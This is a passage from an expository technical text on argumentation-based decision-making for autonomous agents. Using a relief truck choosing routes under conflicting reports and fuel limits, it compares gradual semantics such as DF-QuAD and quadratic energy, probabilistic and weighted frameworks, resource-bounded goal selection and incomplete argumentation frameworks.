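4. "South" stays at 0.5.

The agent goes North. It has not discarded the satellite's warning, which still costs North 0.084.

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) apply both formulas to graphs built by language models and also allow weights on the attacks and supports. These weights let an agent express doubt about whether a report matters separately from doubt about whether it is true. For example, if the truck might be able to ford the river, the agent could give the attack from "down" on "North" a weight of 0.5. The attack would then count for 0.06 instead of 0.12, and North would score 0.658.

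### Where the formulas disagree

Quadratic energy leaves "down" with a strength of 0.366, three times its strength under DF-QuAD, but gives North almost the same score as DF-QuAD does, 0.617. This is because quadratic energy squares the total attack, which makes a weak attack much weaker.

The choice between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy can change the decision. Suppose the bridge is not in question, but two other arguments, each with a strength of 0.2, attack "North": the road may have washed away, and there may be a roadblock. DF-QuAD gives North 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.448, so the agent goes South. Under quadratic energy, the total attack is 0.4 and m is 0.16/1.16 ≈ 0.138, so North scores about 0.603 and the agent goes North.

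| Attack on "North" | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| "Down", weakened by the driver's report | 0.616 | 0.617 |
| Two attackers at 0.2 each | 0.448 | 0.603 |
| "Down" at 0.6, before the driver reports | 0.28 | 0.515 |
| One attacker at 1 | 0 | 0.35 |

Expected utility shows which answer is better. If each obstacle has a probability of 0.2 and the two are independent, North is worth 0.448, which is exactly DF-QuAD's score. If the obstacles always occur together, North is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the agent should go there. Quadratic energy's score is too high in both cases. The error is more serious in the third row, where the agent's only source says that the bridge is down and the truck still goes North under quadratic energy. Even if the agent were certain that the bridge was down, North would keep half its base strength, and the agent would choose it over any option worth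 less than 0.35.

In the quadratic energy model, an attack is one consideration among others, which suits a debate about whether a claim is plausible. But an impassable bridge removes the whole value of the trip, and DF-QuAD's multiplication represents this correctly as long as nothing supports "North".

Under both formulas, a supporting argument can lead the agent to choose an option it cannot carry out. Suppose that the bridge is certainly down and the clinic certainly needs medicine, and the agent enters the need as a supporter of "North" with strength 1. The attack and the support cancel out, North returns to 0.7, and the agent sends the truck to a bridge it cannot cross. The error is in the graph, because the clinic's need is no reason to go if the truck cannot get there. If "down" also attacks the argument about medicine, DF-QuAD reduces North to 0, but quadratic energy still gives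 it 0.56, and the agent still chooses North.

Other semantics widen the spread of scores. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) consider a claim with a base strength of 0.5, an attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics. A fourth formula, modelled on neural networks, gives about 0.35 as stated in the paper, although they report 0.62 and conclude that semantics can even give opposite results. All four formulas therefore lower the claim's strength, but by different amounts.

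### Axioms for comparing semantics

Researchers usually compare such formulas by axioms, properties that a reasonable semantics should have. The literature contains dozens of axioms, and in *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation*, Baroni, Rago and Toni group them and derive the groups from two principles, balance and monotonicity. Potyka's open-mindedness is a further requirement.

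- Balance: an argument ends below its base strength if its attackers outweigh its supporters, above it if the supporters outweigh the attackers, and level with it if they are equal.
- Monotonicity: raising an argument's base strength, strengthening its supporters or weakening its attackers never makes it weaker. In the strict version, each such change makes it stronger.
- Open-mindedness: enough evidence can bring an argument's strength as close to 0 or 1 as one likes.

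Potyka illustrates open-mindedness with an argument whose base strength is 0.9 and whose attackers are also at 0.9. Ten attackers reduce its strength to about 0.01 under quadratic energy. Under the Euler-based semantics, its strength stays at 0.81 even with a hundred attackers, because an argument's strength cannot fall below the square of its base strength.

Alfano and colleagues check twelve axioms and find that quadratic energy satisfies all of them, while DF-QuAD satisfies only seven. Most of DF-QuAD's failures come from saturation. Rago, Čyras and Toni prove in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that one attacker of strength 1 brings the combined attack to its maximum, so further attackers add nothing. Two attackers and one supporter, all of strength 1, therefore leave an argument at its base strength, even though the attackers outnumber the supporter. Saturation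 also explains how Potyka can consider DF-QuAD open-minded while Alfano and colleagues do not. Enough attackers will push an unsupported argument towards 0, but if the argument has even one supporter of strength 1, no number of attackers can push it below its base strength.

The twelve axioms are a poor basis for choosing a semantics for the truck decision. Using the semantics that satisfies all of them, the agent sends the truck to a bridge that its only source reports as impassable, which it does not do using the semantics that fails five. None of the axioms requires an option to lose all its value when a fact makes it impossible.

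Some objections to particular formulas also rest on intuitions that the agent need not share. Alfano and colleagues object that quadratic energy depends only on the difference between attack and support. An argument that starts at 1 falls to 0.2 whether it has two certain attackers and no supporters or seven certain attackers and five certain supporters. Among other changes, they divide this difference by the total amount of attack and support, and one of their new semantics gives 0.9 in the second case because the two sides are nearly even. This may be sensible for a policy debate, but it is wrong for independent witnesses of equal reliability, since seven against five leaves the same odds as two against none.

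### Graphs with cycles

When a graph has no cycles, the agent can compute all the strengths in one pass, starting with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters. Potyka shows that the computation time grows linearly with the size of the graph. In a cycle, each strength depends on the others, so the agent starts from the base strengths and reapplies the formula until the values converge.

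The relief agent avoided this by dropping the satellite's attack on the driver's report. If it restores that attack, DF-QuAD's value for "open" goes from 0.8 to 0.32, 0.704, 0.474, and eventually settles at 0.615, with "down" at 0.231. North then scores 0.538 and still beats South, but its lead shrinks from 0.116 to about 0.04. Dropping the weaker attack therefore made the trip look considerably safer than it does when both attacks are included.

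Argument strengths do not always converge when they are updated repeatedly. In an example from Potyka, one argument has a base strength of 0.9 and another 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. Under DF-QuAD, the first argument's strength goes from 0.9 to 0.18, 0.964 and then 0.065, and ends up jumping between values close to 0 and 1. The strengths also jump between two states under the quadratic energy model. An agent that stopped after a fixed number of rounds would choose according to whether that number was odd or even.

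One remedy is to damp the formula so that attackers and supporters have less effect. Potyka proves that enough damping guarantees convergence, but it sacrifices open-mindedness, the ability of arguments to move a strength far from its initial value. One combination that always converges considers only the strongest attacker and supporter, and can never move a strength by more than 0.25. An option that starts at 0.8 would therefore stay ahead of an unsupported rival that starts at 0.5, whatever the objections to the first option.

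His other remedy keeps the formula but moves each strength only part of the way towards its newly computed value. When each step goes halfway, the two arguments in his example settle at about 0.64 and 0.36. He found no graph on which sufficiently small steps fail, but he also found no proof that they always work.

In *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, Wang and Shen (2026) prove that three new semantics converge on every graph. On random graphs of up to 3,000 arguments, the slowest of the three needed at most 13 rounds. The semantics converge because they give each argument two numbers: an acceptability, which depends on its base strength and supporters, and a rejectability, which depends on its attackers. In the truck graph without the cycle, the version that considers only the strongest attacker and supporter gives North an acceptability of 0.7 and a rejectability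 of 0.29, while South gets 0.5 and 0. Since North has the better acceptability but South has the better rejectability, the agent needs a further rule to combine the two numbers, which Wang and Shen leave for future work.

### Why a strength is not a probability

Strengths are not probabilities, although they lie between 0 and 1 and DF-QuAD multiplies them. Probabilistic argumentation does use probabilities. It takes two forms, and the truck example shows how the probabilities in each differ from strengths.

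The first form puts probabilities on which arguments belong in the graph. To score an argument, the agent considers every graph that results from including or leaving out the uncertain arguments, computes the accepted arguments in each, and adds up the probabilities of the graphs in which that argument is accepted. Suppose "open" belongs in the graph with probability 0.8 and "down" with probability 0.6, independently, and "open" defeats "down" when both are present.

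| Reports in the graph | Probability | "North" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | accepted |
| Only "open" | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | accepted |
| Only "down" | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | rejected |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | accepted |

"North" is accepted with probability 0.88, the same factor by which DF-QuAD multiplied its base strength. The two methods always agree in this way if the arguments are independent, there are no supports or cycles, and each argument attacks at most one other.

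An argument's DF-QuAD strength differs from its probability of acceptance when another argument affects it by two routes. Suppose that two certain objections to North rely on the same satellite image, and that an argument with strength 0.5, that the image is out of date, attacks both. DF-QuAD halves the strength of each objection and multiplies their effects, which leaves North with a quarter of its base strength. But the image is either out of date or not, so either both objections hold or both fail, and North is accepted with probability 0.5.

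Even in the first example, 0.88 is higher than the probability that the bridge is open. If 0.8 and 0.6 are the chances that each source is right, the first and last rows of the table are impossible, because the sources contradict each other and exactly one must be right. The other two rows give 0.32/0.44 ≈ 0.73, as the odds did earlier, so North's DF-QuAD score of 0.616 is well above its expected utility of 0.51. An alternative worth 0.55 would therefore score lower than North despite having a higher expected utility.

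In the second form of probabilistic argumentation, the graph is fixed and a probability expresses how far the agent believes each argument. The attacks restrict which beliefs are reasonable. A common condition is that when one argument attacks another, the agent should not believe both to a degree above 0.5. Beliefs of 0.73 in "open" and 0.27 in "down" meet this condition. So do DF-QuAD's strengths of 0.8 and 0.12, but as probabilities they would leave a 0.08 chance that the bridge is neither open nor down. The condition rules out some beliefs but doesn't determine the exact probabilities, so the agent still needs evidence about how often its sources are right.

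Strengths take far less computation than the first kind of probability. Alfano and colleagues note that the number of possible graphs grows exponentially with the number of uncertain arguments. Thirty uncertain arguments already give more than a billion graphs, while DF-QuAD needs a single pass through one graph if it has no cycles. This is a reason to rank options by strength when nobody can supply a full set of probabilities, but an agent that needs to know how likely the truck is to arrive should not treat a strength as that probability.

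### Disregarding attacks up to a limit

Weighted argument systems assign numbers to attacks and keep the ordinary accept-or-reject semantics. *ConArg* (Bistarelli and Santini, 2012) describes a version in which each attack has a positive weight and the agent has an inconsistency budget β. The agent may disregard any set of attacks whose total weight is at most β. With β = 0, the system is an ordinary argumentation framework.

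*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) gives an example in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. Without a budget for disregarding attacks, this cycle has no stable extension. The attack from c on a weighs 4, and the other two weigh 3 together. A budget of 3 is enough to disregard those two, but not the attack from c. Disregarding both leaves {b, c} as a stable extension, though disregarding only one of them would also break the cycle.

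In the relief agent example, suppose that the reports again attack each other and each attack's weight equals the reliability of the attacking report's source.

| Attack disregarded | Weight | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | South |
| "Down" on "open" | 0.6 | open, North, South |
| "Down" on "North" | 0.6 | North, South |
| "Open" on "down" | 0.8 | down, South |

A budget of 0.6 allows the first three rows, so the agent has several grounded extensions instead of one. "South" belongs to all of them and "North" to only two. The budgets needed to accept each report are more informative. Accepting "open" takes 0.6, compared with 0.8 for "down", which favours the driver.

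In the third row, the agent ignores a factual objection to going North without settling the dispute about the bridge, as also happens when a ranking cancels a one-way attack. A designer can prevent this by giving every attack from a factual argument on a practical one a weight larger than any budget the agent will have.

The extra freedom also makes the computation harder. An ordinary grounded extension is easy to compute, but Bistarelli and Santini report that it is NP-complete to check whether an argument belongs to at least one grounded extension within the budget. Checking whether it belongs to all of them is co-NP-complete, and so is checking whether a given budget is the smallest that makes a set of arguments acceptable. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, so a large graph may take too long for an agent that must decide while a truck waits.

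An inconsistency budget limits which objections the agent may ignore, while a resource budget, such as money, energy or time, limits which actions it can carry out. A full fuel tank is no reason to ignore the satellite's warning. If the trip North takes 60 litres and the tank holds 50, the truck will not get there however much inconsistency the agent tolerates.

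## Budgets that cannot pay for every goal

When a budget covers only one option, such as a single trip, the argument for each option attacks the argument for every other. If the agent drops attacks from less valuable options on more valuable ones, it accepts only the best option, as in the choice between North and South. This works for any number of options, provided one is strictly the best.

The graph gives the same answer as picking the highest number for two reasons. Any two trips together exceed the budget, so pairwise attacks describe the shortage completely. The agent also makes only one trip, so it can gain only that trip's worth. Both conditions may fail when the budget covers several actions. The agent may then pursue several goals at once, so it chooses among sets of plans, where a plan is a way of reaching one goal.

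### Separate arguments for beliefs, desires and plans

*An Argumentation-Based Approach for Practical Reasoning* (Rahwan and Amgoud, 2006) compares arguments partly by the worth of the agent's desires (states of affairs it would like to bring about) and the cost of the resources its plans use. It has separate argumentation frameworks for beliefs, desires and plans. The relief agent would use them in turn to settle whether the bridge is open, decide whether the clinic's shortage is a reason to want to supply it, and select plans for the desires it has adopted.

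Suppose the agent scores a plan by subtracting 0.01 per litre of fuel from the worth of the desire. For a village worth 0.7, a 45-litre route scores 0.25 and a 20-litre route scores 0.5, so the agent prefers the 20-litre route.

Subtracting a penalty for fuel from each plan's score does not limit the total fuel the agent uses. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per litre, and two villages are each worth 0.7 and take 30 litres to reach. Both plans score 0.4 and look worthwhile, but together they need 60 litres and the tank holds 50. The agent still needs an attack between the plans to represent the shortage. The penalty can also make the agent use too little fuel. A plan worth 0.2 that needs 30 litres scores −0.1, so the agent would reject it even if it had no other use for the fuel.

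### Choosing intentions in one step

Separating desires from plans can also make the agent miss a goal it could have reached. Suppose it treats supplying North and supplying South as rival desires and adopts the more valuable one, North. It then looks for a plan and finds that the trip takes 60 litres, more than it has, but it has already rejected South, which it could have supplied. Amgoud, Devred and Lagasquie-Schiex (2008), in *A constrained argumentation system for practical reasoning*, identify this error in two-step systems, including Rahwan and Amgoud's. An agent that reconsidered its desires whenever planning failed would recover, but it might have to do so many times.

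Their own system computes the agent's intentions, the desires it will actually pursue, in one step. A single graph contains three kinds of argument:

- Factual arguments support beliefs.
- Explanatory arguments show that the circumstances justify a desire.
- Instrumental arguments show that the agent has a plan for a desire.

An instrumental argument exists only if the agent believes the plan's preconditions hold. The relief agent does not believe it has 60 litres, so it has no instrumental argument for North and adopts South as its intention.

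Each extension must also satisfy a constraint, which is a logical formula about the arguments it contains:

C = ⋀ᵢ (πᵢ ⇒ ⋁ⱼ δⱼ)

πᵢ is an instrumental argument, and the δⱼ are the explanatory arguments for the same desire. Under this formula, an extension may contain a plan only if it also contains a reason to want what the plan achieves. The agent looks for the largest admissible sets that satisfy this constraint.

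In an example from Amgoud and colleagues, a researcher has to present a paper at a conference in Portugal on the day of a sister's wedding. The desires to visit Portugal and to attend the wedding are both justified and have plans, but the plans conflict. The system returns two possible sets of intentions, one for each desire, and cannot choose between them because it has no preferences. Amgoud and colleagues leave preferences and the costs of plans for later work.

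They prove that every set of intentions is consistent under stable semantics, but the constraint can leave the agent with no stable extension. Suppose the agent has a workable plan to supply a town that needs nothing. The constraint excludes the plan, but no argument attacks it. A stable extension must attack every argument it leaves out, so none exists here. Preferred extensions always exist in this system, and their intentions are also consistent, because the consistency proof requires only that no argument in the extension attacks another.

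Plans conflict in this system when their preconditions or effects contradict each other. A designer would therefore have to write a fuel shortage into the plans, for example by recording that one trip leaves 20 litres in the tank and the other needs 30.

### Turning a shortage into attacks

Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues (2020), in *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Identifying and Dealing with Incompatibilities Among Procedural Goals*, instead derive attacks directly from the resources that plans need. Like Rahwan and Amgoud, they represent a plan as a tree of rules in which resources and lesser goals lead to a further goal. They add the beliefs and actions on which the plan depends. Their example is a cleaning robot, whose goals can be incompatible in three ways:

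- Terminal incompatibility: the robot must be working to clean a patch of floor, but out of operation to have its antenna repaired.
- Resource incompatibility: the battery has enough charge to clean either of two patches, but not both.
- Superfluity: the robot has noticed a dirty patch, and another robot asks it to mop the same patch.

Superfluity matters for a budget because the agent would otherwise pay twice for one result.

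Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020), in *Resolving Resource Incompatibilities in Intelligent Agents*, give a procedure for detecting shortages and choosing which goals to keep:

1. Remove every goal that the agent could not afford even by itself.
2. For each resource, list the remaining goals that need it and add up their needs. If the total exceeds the supply, the listed goals form an incompatible set.
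3. Make the goals in each incompatible set attack one another, and keep an attack only if the attacker is worth more than its target.
4. Compute the grounded extension.

In a small example, the agent has 60 units of energy and 4 of time. Goal g₁ needs 70 units of energy, so the agent removes it immediately. Goal g₂ needs 35 units of energy and 2 of time, and g₃ needs 3 of time. The agent has enough energy for both g₂ and g₃, but together they need 5 units of time, so they attack each other.

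A larger example has eight goals, with worths falling in steps of 0.1 from 0.9 for g₁ to 0.2 for g₈. The incompatible sets are {g₁, g₂}, {g₂, g₄}, {g₃, g₄}, {g₁, g₅, g₆, g₇} and {g₂, g₈}. The grounded extension grows as follows:

1. F(∅) = {g₁, g₃}. Nothing is worth more than g₁, and the only rival of g₃ is the less valuable g₄.
2. F({g₁, g₃}) = {g₁, g₃, g₈}. The only goal that defeats g₈ is g₂, and g₁ defeats g₂.
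3. Nothing new comes in, and the computation stops.

The agent keeps g₁, g₃ and g₈, with a total worth of 1.8. But g₂, g₃ and g₅ are also pairwise compatible, and their total worth is 2.0. The procedure therefore does not select the most valuable combination even in its own example.

The rule for ties also needs correcting. As written, a goal defeats another only if it is strictly more valuable. If all eight goals were equally valuable, no attack would succeed, and the agent would accept every goal despite the shortages. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues report an empty grounded extension for this case, which is correct only if equally valuable goals defeat each other. They then let the agent choose between the preferred extensions {g₁, g₃, g₈} and {g₁, g₄, g₈}, but the corrected rule also produces others, including {g₂, g₃, g₅}.

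They admit that the second step causes a further drawback. Suppose three goals need 20, 30 and 50 units of energy and the agent has 50. The total is 100, so all three goals attack one another, although the agent has enough energy for the first two together.

To deal with this, they propose two algorithms that do not use an argument graph. One, for goals that compete for more than one resource, accepts the most valuable goals first and deducts the resources they use, so a less valuable goal can still be accepted if enough is left. The next table shows their example, with the goals in order of value. The "Graph" column gives the results of applying the four-step procedure to the same data.

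| Goal | Resource A | Resource B | Resource C | Resource D | Graph | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 30 | 0 | 5 | 0 | keep | keep |
| g₂ | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | drop | keep |
| g₄ | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | drop | drop |
| g₆ | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | keep | drop |
| g₇ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | keep | keep |
| g₈ | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | drop | drop |
| g₉ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | drop | drop |
| Available | 50 | 10 | 10 | 25 | | |

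Together, goals g₁ and g₂ use exactly the 50 available units of A. They still attack each other in the graph, because adding g₈ raises the total need for A to 100. The agent then drops g₂ and keeps the less valuable g₆ instead.

The other algorithm is for goals that each compete for only one resource, and it keeps only the most valuable goal in each incompatible set. It applies to the case of 20, 30 and 50 units, so the agent would still keep just one goal. Using the first algorithm for every case would avoid this.

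### Three goals that fit only in pairs

A more careful agent would add an attack between two goals only if the two together exceed the budget. The goals that need 20 and 30 units would then no longer conflict. But suppose the relief agent has 50 litres and wants to supply three villages, A, B and C, each needing 20 litres. Any two trips take 40 litres, so there are no attacks. The grounded extension therefore contains all three plans, and the agent sets out to use 60 litres when it has only 50.

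No choice of attacks between these three arguments solves the problem. Suppose that {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} were all preferred extensions. Members of an extension do not attack each other, so none of the three arguments would attack another. The set {A, B, C} would then be conflict-free, and it would defend all its members because each pair already defends its own. It would therefore be an admissible set larger than any of the pairs, so the pairs could not be preferred. *Compact Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) uses the same fact about pairs to study which collections of extensions a framework can have.

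Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that three plans may be incompatible even when every two of them are compatible, but assume for simplicity that this never happens. The procedure that adds up needs detects the shortage, but it then makes all three plans attack one another, so at most one survives and 30 litres stay in the tank.

One fix is to let several arguments attack together, an idea that *On the Equivalence between Logic Programming and SETAF* (2024) credits to a 2006 paper by Nielsen and Parsons. The attacker becomes a non-empty set of arguments, so the attack relation is R ⊆ (2^A \ {∅}) × A, where 2^A is the set of all subsets of A. *Rediscovering Argumentation Principles Utilizing Collective Attacks* (2022) explains that the usual notions of conflict and defence carry over. A set of arguments is in conflict if some subset of it attacks one of its members.

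The fuel shortage then becomes three attacks: {A, B} attacks C, {A, C} attacks B, and {B, C} attacks A. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) calls frameworks of this form "strongly symmetric", meaning that swapping the target with any attacker always gives another attack. Each pair of villages is conflict-free and attacks the village it leaves out, so the three pairs are the stable extensions, and the agent can no longer accept all three plans.

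The agent still has to choose a pair. Suppose that A is worth 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.3, and that an attack fails if its target is worth more than at least one of the attackers. Then only the attack on C succeeds, so the grounded extension is {A, B}.

Large budgets can require a very large number of such attacks. If a tank holds 100 litres and each of 20 plans uses 10, every set of 11 plans is a separate conflict. These 167,960 sets produce more than 1.8 million attacks.

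The agent can avoid this by checking the budget outside the graph. It computes the admissible sets as usual, discards those whose total cost exceeds the budget, and takes the largest of the rest. For the three villages, Amgoud and colleagues' system could do this by adding the condition ¬(A ∧ B ∧ C) to its constraint. The preferred extensions would again be the three pairs, but there would be no stable extension because no argument would attack the village left out. With no objection in the graph to explain why that village gets nothing, the agent would have to cite the budget itself.

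### When two cheaper goals are worth more

Even when attacks between pairs of goals describe a shortage exactly, resolving each attack in favor of the goal worth more can leave the agent with less total value than it could have gained. Suppose an agent has a budget of 50 units. One goal is worth 0.6 and needs all 50 units, while two others are worth 0.5 each and need 20 and 30. The first goal conflicts with each of the others, which are compatible with each other. It defeats both because it is worth more than either, so the agent gains 0.6 instead of the 1.0 that the other two would have provided together.

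The loss can be much larger. If the expensive goal had ten rivals, each worth 0.5 and needing 5 units, it would defeat them all, and the agent would give up goals worth 5.0 in total for one worth 0.6. Attacks by sets do not help, because each conflict is between two goals. The loss arises because goals are compared one pair at a time, even though the agent must give up several to pursue the expensive one.

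Amgoud and Prade's 2007 framework compares whole sets of plans instead. Its input includes a list of minimal conflicts, each a set of plans of any size, so it can directly represent the three villages and also a single plan that the agent cannot carry out. The agent finds the largest conflict-free sets of plans and ranks them by the justified desires they achieve. It may prefer one set to another if the first achieves all the desires that the second does and more, or if it achieves a greater number of desires.

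Their example is an agent that wants to travel to central Africa and to finish a paper. It can get tickets from an agency or a friend, and a vaccination at a hospital or from a doctor, which gives four travel plans. Working on the paper rules out the agency and the hospital, so it is compatible only with the plan that uses the friend and the doctor. There are two maximal conflict-free sets, one with all four travel plans and the other with the compatible travel plan and the plan to work. The agent chooses the second set because it achieves both desires. If the agent counted arguments instead of desires, it would choose the first set, by four to two, although three of the travel plans are superfluous.

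Counting desires gives the right answer when two goals worth 0.5 compete with one worth 0.6, but it ignores how much each desire is worth. If the agent adds up worths instead, it is solving the knapsack problem, a standard problem in optimisation. Goal i has worth wᵢ and cost cᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if the agent pursues the goal and 0 if not. With a budget of B, the task is to

maximise Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, subject to Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B.

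The next table compares several rules for a budget of 50 and goals that cost 50, 20 and 30. The two cases differ only in what the goals are worth.

| Rule | Worths 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | Worths 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| More valuable goals defeat less valuable rivals | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Take goals in order of worth while they fit | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Take goals in order of worth per unit of cost while they fit | 1.0 | 0.8 |
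| Choose the affordable set with the most goals | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Knapsack | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Only the knapsack solution is best in both cases. Solving the problem exactly can be very slow in general, but when costs are whole numbers, the steps a standard method needs are roughly proportional to the number of goals times the budget. With 100 goals and a budget of 50, that is about 5,000 steps, so speed is rarely a reason to use pairwise defeats instead.

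A better reason is that adding up the goals' worths makes no sense if the numbers only rank them. The designer may also want the most important goal to take priority over any number of lesser ones, as when life comes before property. It is then correct to let the most valuable goal defeat its rivals. The sum is also misleading if two goals serve the same end, because the agent would count the benefit twice.

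### What argumentation offers in exchange

A knapsack program needs a fixed list of goals, each with a known value and resource requirement. The relief agent may have to argue about all of these. A trip to a village, for example, might take 20 litres if the bridge is open but 45 by a detour. The agent can use factual arguments to decide which figure to assume and explanatory arguments to decide which goals to include, and then let an optimiser choose among them. This avoids the losses that pairwise defeats cause and still lets the agent handle contradictory reports.

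Combining argumentation with an optimiser requires a safety margin when the facts are in doubt. Suppose the agent accepts that the bridge is open and plans two trips that use 20 and 30 litres, emptying its tank. If the bridge is down, the same trips need 75 litres. An optimiser that receives only the fuel estimates for an open bridge has no basis for keeping any fuel in reserve.

Argumentation also leaves a record of why the agent adopted or dropped a goal. Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues, in *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, describe agents whose goals pass through four stages: activation, evaluation, deliberation and checking. The agent stores the arguments for and against each change in a goal's status. In their example, a user asks why an agent has activated the goal of taking a man to hospital. A partial explanation cites only the accepted arguments,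 while a complete one uses the whole graph of arguments. The researchers describe the wording as very understandable for humans but report no user tests.

This record can show that the agent wanted to supply the clinic because a report of a medicine shortage withstood an objection, which a list of worths and costs cannot. But an optimiser can also show why it left out an affordable goal, by solving the problem again with that goal included and reporting how much total worth the agent would lose. For villages A, B and C, worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the best plan that includes C is worth 0.8, compared with 0.9 for A and B.

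### Planning under a cost limit

Adding up the resources needed for separate goals can overstate the total, because one action may serve several goals. Supplying two villages on the same road might take 30 litres of fuel each on separate trips, but only 35 litres in total on a single trip. With a budget of 50 litres, a knapsack program and the procedure based on adding up needs would both rule out supplying both villages, because they would count 60 litres.

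Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, start with a finished plan that exceeds its budget because the budget has been cut. They remove actions that serve less valuable goals, so that the remaining actions have the greatest possible utility, stay within the new budget and can still be carried out in their original order. They prove that the decision version of this problem is NP-complete and give two exact methods, one of which uses integer linear programming. The cost of an action that serves two goals is counted only once. The methods do not use arguments, so disputes about what an action costs or whether a goal is worthwhile must be settled beforehand.

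In other work, the budget limits the arguments themselves. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) examines whether, in deliberative polling, a limited number of justifications can together cover every topic on a list. For example, if one justification covers cost and safety, another safety and fairness, and a third fairness alone, the first two cover all three topics. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete too, by showing that it contains the classic set cover problem. An agent could use such a selection to keep an explanation short, but a selection that covers every topic may not include the strongest arguments.

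Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, combine argumentation with planning more directly. Their agent compares policies, which specify an action for each state and time. For each possible outcome of a policy, it builds an argument for choosing that policy. An outcome of one policy attacks an outcome of another if the second outcome violates a moral theory that the first does not, and the second policy was also more likely to violate that theory. The agent looks for a policy with no attacked outcomes or, if there is none, the policy least likely to lead to one.

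For example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, one can object that the research could have succeeded and saved lives. There is no such objection if it does the research and fails, because it took the better chance at the time.

Kolker and colleagues test the approach on a probabilistic version of the case of Hal and Carla's insulin. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of two hours, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. Each death counts as −10, so waiting has an expected utility of −8.4. Taking the insulin at once has an expected utility of −5, because it may kill Hal, Carla or both. Taking the insulin is therefore better under a theory that counts only deaths, but waiting is better under a duty not to steal. The people responsible for the system can rank such theories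 or leave them tied.

Kolker and colleagues also extend the model to tasks with ordinary goals and costs. An agent with a fixed budget could discard every policy that exceeds it and then choose the remaining policy with the fewest serious objections. No objection, however strong, could then make the agent exceed its budget. Comparing whole policies also lets the agent consider two cheap goals as one package, so an expensive goal can't defeat them separately. This requires many comparisons, since even 20 goals that the agent may pursue or drop independently give more than a million packages.

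## Deciding now or paying for more information and computation

So far the relief agent has worked only with reports it already had. It could also wait for another report, phone a witness or let a program run longer, but each of these uses money, fuel or time. Before doing any of them, the agent should work out whether the result could change its choice and how much it can expect to gain.

### Graphs with open questions

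An incomplete argumentation framework is a tuple (A, A?, R, R?), where A and R contain the certain arguments and attacks, and A? and R? contain the uncertain ones. A completion resolves all the uncertainty by adding any subset of A? to A and any subset of R? to R, then removing attacks that involve an absent argument. Each completion is an ordinary argumentation framework, so the agent can apply any semantics to it.

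Odekerken, Borg and Bex, in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, use completions to define two properties:

- Stability: an argument is stable if it has the same status in every completion.
- Relevance: adding an uncertain item is relevant to a status if, for some way of settling all the other doubts, the argument has that status with the item and a different status without it. Removing an item can be relevant in the same way.

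They define relevance using the smallest sets of answers that make an argument stable, and they prove that this definition is equivalent to this test.

Suppose the satellite service has reported that the bridge is down and the driver has not yet called. A second satellite service, also with a reliability of 0.6, may publish a bulletin confirming that the bridge is down. The certain arguments are "down", "North" and "South", and the uncertain ones are "open" and "bulletin". As in the two-step method, the two options do not attack each other. "Down" and "bulletin" both attack "North", and "open" would defeat them both because the driver's reliability is 0.8.

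| Driver reports "open" | Bulletin appears | Grounded extension | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | down, South | South |
| no | yes | down, bulletin, South | South |
| yes | no | open, North, South | North |
| yes | yes | open, North, South | North |

"North" is not stable, because the agent rejects it in two completions and accepts it in the other two. The driver's call is relevant. The bulletin is irrelevant because, whether or not the driver calls, it doesn't change whether the agent accepts "North". The agent should therefore try to reach the driver and not wait for the bulletin.

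This conclusion depends on how the agent weighs reports. In the earlier probability calculation, a second report of "down" changed the choice from North to South. A question can therefore be irrelevant to an agent that ranks single reports but decisive for one that adds up evidence.

An agent should test whether its choice is stable, as well as whether its arguments are. If South were worth 0.8, the agent would go there in all four rows, even though the status of "North" still varied. The test covers only the doubts someone has listed. If nobody thought of a landslide, a choice that passes the test may still be wrong.

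Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, make this limit explicit by assuming a finite "universe" that contains every argument that could come up. They bring stability from earlier work on rule-based arguments into Dung's abstract setting and suggest using it in negotiation. If an agent finds that its argument for its favourite offer can never become acceptable, it can stop defending that offer and propose another.

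### The complexity of stability and relevance

Each uncertain item can double the number of completions, and complexity theory describes how far an agent can avoid checking them all. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the graph. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are the corresponding classes when the checking program can also call a solver for NP problems, and Σ₃ᵖ is one level higher. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

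The next table gives the class for which each problem is complete, according to Odekerken, Borg and Bex. (Stable extensions, defined earlier, are unrelated to stability.)

| The argument is in | Accepted in one graph? | Accepted in every completion? | Is an item relevant to acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the grounded extension | P | coNP | NP |
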